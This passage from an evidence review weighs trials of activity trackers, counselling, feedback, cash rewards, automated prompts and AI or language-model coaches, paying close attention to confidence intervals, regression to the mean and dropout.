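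Support may also have to continue for its benefits to last. In the months after pharmacists stopped helping patients manage their blood pressure, the benefit shrank or disappeared.

### Trackers with and without counselling

The evidence for adding support to activity trackers is weaker. *Consumer-Based Wearable Activity Trackers Increase Physical Activity Participation* (Brickwood, Watson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 28 randomised trials. It divided the programmes into those based on the tracker and those that combined it with counselling, group sessions, telephone calls or payments.

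| Programme | Extra steps a day (95% confidence interval) | Standardised effect on steps | Standardised effect on moderate or vigorous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the tracker | 475 (190 to 784) | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Tracker with other support | 685 (316 to 1,080) | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The results of this review do not justify Malaikah's conclusion that structured support is necessary. The two effects on steps differ by only 0.06, with a confidence interval of about −0.13 to 0.25 if the estimates are independent. The difference for moderate or vigorous activity is 0.16, which chance could also explain. Tracker-based programmes also increased steps without any counselling.

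Those programmes included more than data, however. Brickwood and colleagues counted a programme as tracker-based even if it included regular emails, text messages or an app, and every trial in the review used some technique for changing behaviour, such as a goal. The comparison therefore shows roughly what human support adds to a programme that already has software support.

Only three of the 28 trials directly compared a tracker with a tracker plus other support. Two added payments, and people walked more. The third added personal coaching, and activity stayed higher throughout its four weeks.

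A trial by Shuger and colleagues, described in *Impact of remote patient monitoring on clinical outcomes*, separated the device from the coaching more clearly. It assigned 197 overweight or obese adults to a self-help manual, a group weight-loss programme, an armband that tracked their energy use, or the armband and the group programme together. After nine months, only the group given both had lost a significant amount of weight. This fits the idea that data and support work better together, but each group had only about 50 people, so the trial could have missed a modest effect from the armband or the programme alone.

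Researchers have done less to isolate the effect of goals. In the small trial by Takano and colleagues, people whose Fitbits gave them daily goals did no better than people who saw only their data. According to an AEA RCT Registry entry updated in February 2026, a British health insurer tested whether easier goals would help by randomising 714 members who had recorded little activity. Everyone could earn a £5 voucher each week by collecting 12 points. Some members needed fewer steps to earn points at first, and most of these could also win a £15 bonus for succeeding in all six weeks.

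Members with easier goals and a bonus met their weekly goal more often, but their step counts did not detectably rise. If the office worker's goal falls from 7,000 steps to 5,000, for example, she can meet it every day without walking more than she did in January. An app that reports how many users reach their goals could therefore show a large improvement even if nobody walks more.

### Feedback from a person or from a template

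A person who keeps a food diary can review the entries herself, or someone else can read them and send feedback. Krukowski, Denton and König (2024), in *Impact of feedback generation and presentation on self-monitoring behaviors, dietary intake*, reviewed 19 studies with 3,261 participants. All the participants monitored themselves, but the groups in each study received different feedback, or one group received none.

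Adding feedback increased physical activity by 0.29 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.43), or about 725 steps a day on the assumptions used earlier. The review originally gave a figure of 0.73. In a *Correction* the following month, the reviewers explained that they had entered two standard errors as standard deviations. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so in a group of 25 this mistake makes an effect look five times as large as it is. The corrected average still depends on half of the studies, since the rest found no significant effect. One of the larger effects came from a study that also set goals, which fits the view that feedback needs a standard.

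Four of the studies compared feedback from people with feedback from algorithms. According to Malaikah's summary, messages written by practitioners worked better. *Examining weekly facilitated group sessions and counselor‐crafted self‐monitoring feedback on treatment outcome* gives an example of the difference. In one group, a counsellor reviewed each participant's week and wrote an email that praised successes, pointed out problems and suggested what to try. The other group received stock messages by email. For each of diet, activity, weighing and coursework, participants got one of three texts, depending on whether they had kept their records fully, partly or not at all.

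People may respond better to a counsellor because they know that someone will notice if they stop. Krukowski and colleagues mention supportive accountability theory, which holds that people engage more with a programme when a person supports them. But a counsellor's email is also more specific than a stock message, and that alone might explain its advantage. In the largest of the four studies, with 828 Brazilian adults, the coached group also received emotional support and help making plans.

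These studies therefore compared people against fairly crude templates. A language model can read a week of records and write an individual reply in seconds, so the results do not show how well current AI would do.

### Paying people to walk

A small payment could get the office worker to take the walk that present bias makes her skip. When the payments ended, the walk would again be worth −0.2 to her, as in the earlier example, unless she had formed a habit that made it easier. If she had started to see walking as paid work, the effort might feel like 5.3 instead of 5, and the walk would be worth −0.5, less than before the payments began.

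Finkelstein and colleagues (2016) tested rewards in the year-long TRIPPA trial, which recruited 800 people at 13 organisations in Singapore, most of them in sedentary jobs. *The influence of a consumer-wearable activity tracker on sedentary time* describes four groups of about 200 people: one received no tracker, one received a Fitbit, and two received a Fitbit and could earn money for meeting step goals, either for charity or for themselves. The rewards lasted six months. The researchers measured everyone's activity with a separate, sealed device at the start, at six months and at 12 months.

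*Exercise in Obesity* reports that cash had worked best at six months, increasing moderate or vigorous activity by 29 minutes a week (confidence interval 10 to 47). Six months after the rewards ended, the control group had become less active, but the groups that had received only a tracker, or a tracker and charity rewards, had avoided much of this decline. The cash group no longer had a clear advantage. None of the programmes improved weight or blood pressure.

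Cash may have replaced people's own reasons for walking, leaving them with less motivation once the payments stopped. The trial cannot confirm this because it measured how much people moved, not why. A year after receiving a Fitbit, people who had only the tracker were more active than people without one, which counts against the claim that data do nothing by themselves. However, a Fitbit has goals and reminders built in, and the benefit was a smaller decline in activity rather than a lasting rise.

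Carrot Rewards, a much larger Canadian programme, paid people far less. Its app gave users four cents for each day they met a step goal, or at most $14.60 a year, and more than 500,000 people used it over two years. Western University (2025) reports that the payments were no longer necessary after a year, because users had formed a habit. But the study had no control group and compared users' step counts only with their own earlier counts. To show that payments had become unnecessary, researchers would have to stop them for a randomly chosen group of users and continue them for the rest.

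Western University also suggests that payments may have harmed people who were already active, because those who walked more than 10,000 steps a day at the start were walking less two years later. Chance could produce some of that decline. Suppose a woman walks 9,200 steps a day on average over the long run, with a daily standard deviation of 3,000. Her average over a fortnight will exceed 10,000 about 16% of the time. A group chosen for high early counts will include people like her whose counts were unusually high that fortnight, and their counts will tend to fall afterwards even if the app has no effect. For the same reason, people chosen for low early counts will tend to improve.

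### Prompts for people who already have a tracker

Prompts are the cheapest addition, since an app can send one to a million people for almost nothing. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google trial of prompts that enrolled 13,463 American Fitbit users who said they walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day. Everyone could still see their own data, and the researchers varied only the messages.

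A control group received no messages. The other three groups received one a day for 60 days, at six in the morning or three in the afternoon, all from the same collection. For one group, a computer chose the message and the time at random. For another, it followed a fixed rule based on a survey of what stopped each person from being active, using the COM-B model's categories. For the last group, it used reinforcement learning, trying different options and gradually favouring messages after which people walked more.

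| Prompts | People analysed | Extra steps a day in month 1, compared with no prompts | Extra steps a day in month 2, compared with no prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,902 | 78 (−79 to 234) | 63 (−102 to 228) |
| Fixed rule | 2,003 | 58 (−97 to 212) | 75 (−87 to 237) |
| Adaptive | 1,993 | 296 (140 to 452) | 210 (46 to 374) |

Ordinary prompts thus had no detectable effect, and even a benefit of 250 steps a day is unlikely. In the first month, adaptive prompts did better than random or fixed ones. In the second, they still did better than no prompts, but not clearly better than random or fixed ones. Lee and colleagues' four primary comparisons were all at two months, and none was statistically significant.

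The control group's steps also rose, from about 5,600 a day to 6,050 in the first month. Joining a study may have encouraged people, and many joined in late winter and were walking in spring. Lee and colleagues had also selected people with low step counts, so some would have improved by chance. Without a control group, the adaptive prompts would have appeared to add more than 600 steps a day, over twice their measured effect.

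Under the fixed rule, people who reported poor surroundings for exercise received more messages about using those surroundings, and users rated these messages worst. Their comments suggest that following the messages often required pavements or stairs that were not there. The survey had correctly identified a constraint that messages could not remove.

Only 7,711 of the 13,463 participants (57%) entered the main analysis. About 1,500 withdrew, while others walked too much to qualify or wore their Fitbits on too few days. The analysis included 59% of the adaptive group but 55% of the control group, whose members may have lost interest because they received no messages. If inactive people were the most likely to leave, the control group's greater losses made it look more active than it was and hid part of the benefit. If the adaptive messages mainly kept enthusiasts in the study, the analysis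 overstated the benefit. Lee and colleagues still call long-term retention a challenge in the version that a medical journal accepted in August 2026.

The exit survey gives reason to be cautious about relying on users' opinions. Of the control group members who answered it, 49% said they would recommend the prompts to friends or family, although they had never received any.

For the office worker, 296 extra steps would be about three minutes of walking. That is well below the 775 steps a day that Hamdani and colleagues regarded as enough to matter for people with health conditions. Lee and colleagues reply that small gains can add up to a substantial public benefit because an app can reach many people at little extra cost. This is reasonable if the gains last, but a 60-day trial is too short to show that they do. Prompts this weak would not get most inactive people to the level their doctors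 recommend.

*NudgeRank* (2024) reports effects of a similar size from an automated system that sent 1.12 million prompts over 12 weeks. In one group, people who received prompts walked 3,088 steps a day and those who did not walked 2,909, a difference of 179. In another, more active group, the difference was about 70. People opened only 13% of the prompts. People who opened more prompts also walked more, but keen walkers may be more willing to read messages about walking.

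A small trial of text messages found a far larger effect. *Use of Consumer Wearable Devices to Promote Physical Activity* describes 48 outpatients in Baltimore who all wore trackers. Those who could see their data and also received texts walked 2,534 more steps a day than those who only saw their data, and 3,376 more than those who could not see it. By subtraction, seeing the data added about 840 steps a day, a third as many as the texts added. These figures are very imprecise because each group had perhaps 16 people, and clinic patients may take a text more seriously than Fitbit users take a notification.

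### How quickly prompts wear off

People may respond to a message because it is new. *Impact of remote patient monitoring on clinical outcomes* describes a trial by Wang and colleagues in which 67 overweight or obese adults wore Fitbits and some also received texts three times a day. The texts increased activity slightly, but only for one week.

In PEARL, the advantage of adaptive prompts fell from 296 steps to 210, which looks like the start of the same decline. The day-by-day analysis estimated that the advantage shrank by 0.6 steps a day, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 3.4 to a gain of 2.2, so the advantage could have been shrinking quickly or growing.

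People may get used to a prompt even when its content is personal. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) used AI to make videos that showed each participant's face on someone with a fitter body doing the exercises well. In a four-week study of 31 people, those who watched the videos kept performing better than a control group, but their improvement slowed after two weeks. In interviews, participants described getting used to the videos but also adopting the fitter version of themselves as a goal. If that is right, a prompt could stop attracting attention and still leave people with a useful goal. But people who start exercising often improve fastest at first, so the slowdown may have had little to do with the videos.

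### Conversation with a language model

A coach can ask why someone missed a walk and help change the plan, which a notification cannot do. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise app with a language-model coach. The coach asked users about their goals and circumstances, planned each week with them and changed the plan on request. For four weeks, 54 people used either this app or a version without the language model. Both versions showed users their data and let them set goals and make plans, so the comparison isolates what the model added.

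People with the coach spent more than five times as long in the app as people without it. They came to believe more strongly that their activity was good for them, enjoyed exercise more, and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. But they were not clearly more active. The share of people who met the usual recommendation of 150 minutes a week doubled in both groups.

Jörke and colleagues suggest that the change in attitudes could lead to more exercise later. It might, since people who enjoy exercise have a better reason to keep doing it. But the experiments on intentions described earlier show that a change of mind can lead to a much smaller change in behaviour, and nobody followed these users for long enough to find out whether they exercised more. The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect on activity. With 27 people in each group, a standardised effect had to be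 about 0.77 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and its designers did not intend it to establish significant differences. The study also cannot show that the app caused the doubling in both groups, because there was no group without an app.

There is limited evidence that earlier AI coaches increase physical activity. *The role of Artificial Intelligence in interventions to reduce physical inactivity* (Harrison, Kirby and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 randomised trials with 3,282 participants, fewer than half as many as PEARL analysed. Five trials of chatbot apps gave little evidence that the apps increase activity. Twelve trials of software that selected messages gave some evidence of higher step counts, but not of more activity overall. Most of the trials had a high risk of bias, and none used a large language model.

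*Supplementary Information C*, an appendix of trial summaries, describes a small trial in which everyone received a home blood pressure monitor and either a coaching app or an app that only tracked the readings. After six months, people with the coaching app reported about 27 more minutes of exercise a week than the others. The confidence interval ran from 5 minutes less to 59 minutes more, so the trial did not settle whether coaching increased exercise.

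### When an AI programme matches human coaches

The strongest result for automated coaching comes from a Johns Hopkins University trial that Mathioudakis and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2025. EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* describes the trial and a 2026 follow-up by Lalani and colleagues. In the original trial, researchers randomly assigned 368 overweight or obese adults with prediabetes (raised blood sugar that is not yet diabetes) to either an automated app or a referral to a standard diabetes prevention course, in which a human coach led group sessions by video.

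After a year, the app was "non-inferior" to human coaching on a measure that combined weight loss, physical activity and blood sugar, meaning its results were not worse by more than a margin the researchers had set in advance. People assigned to the app typically started after 11 days, compared with 26 for the human programme, and used it more steadily over the year.

Human coaching scored higher than the app on every aspect of acceptability that Lalani and colleagues measured, and its lowest score was above the app's highest. Of the people who had the app, 46.5% would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of those with a human coach would have preferred the app. The app did not attempt conversation, so a language model might narrow the gap. A less satisfying programme may lose more people outside a trial, where no researcher is following their progress.

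This trial compared two ways of delivering a full programme to change behaviour. No group received data alone, so the trial cannot show that data are enough or that coaches are unnecessary. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of people reach their targets with either programme. The trial would give the same result whether 10% or 30% would have reached them with data alone. The blood pressure trials did include groups that received data alone, and in those groups the monitor made little difference.

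Some of the app's success may also come from easier access. Participants with the app could use it whenever they liked, while those with a referral had to enrol in a course and attend at fixed times. A hospital cleaner who works nights, for example, may benefit more from a programme she can open at four in the morning than from a better one that meets while she is asleep.
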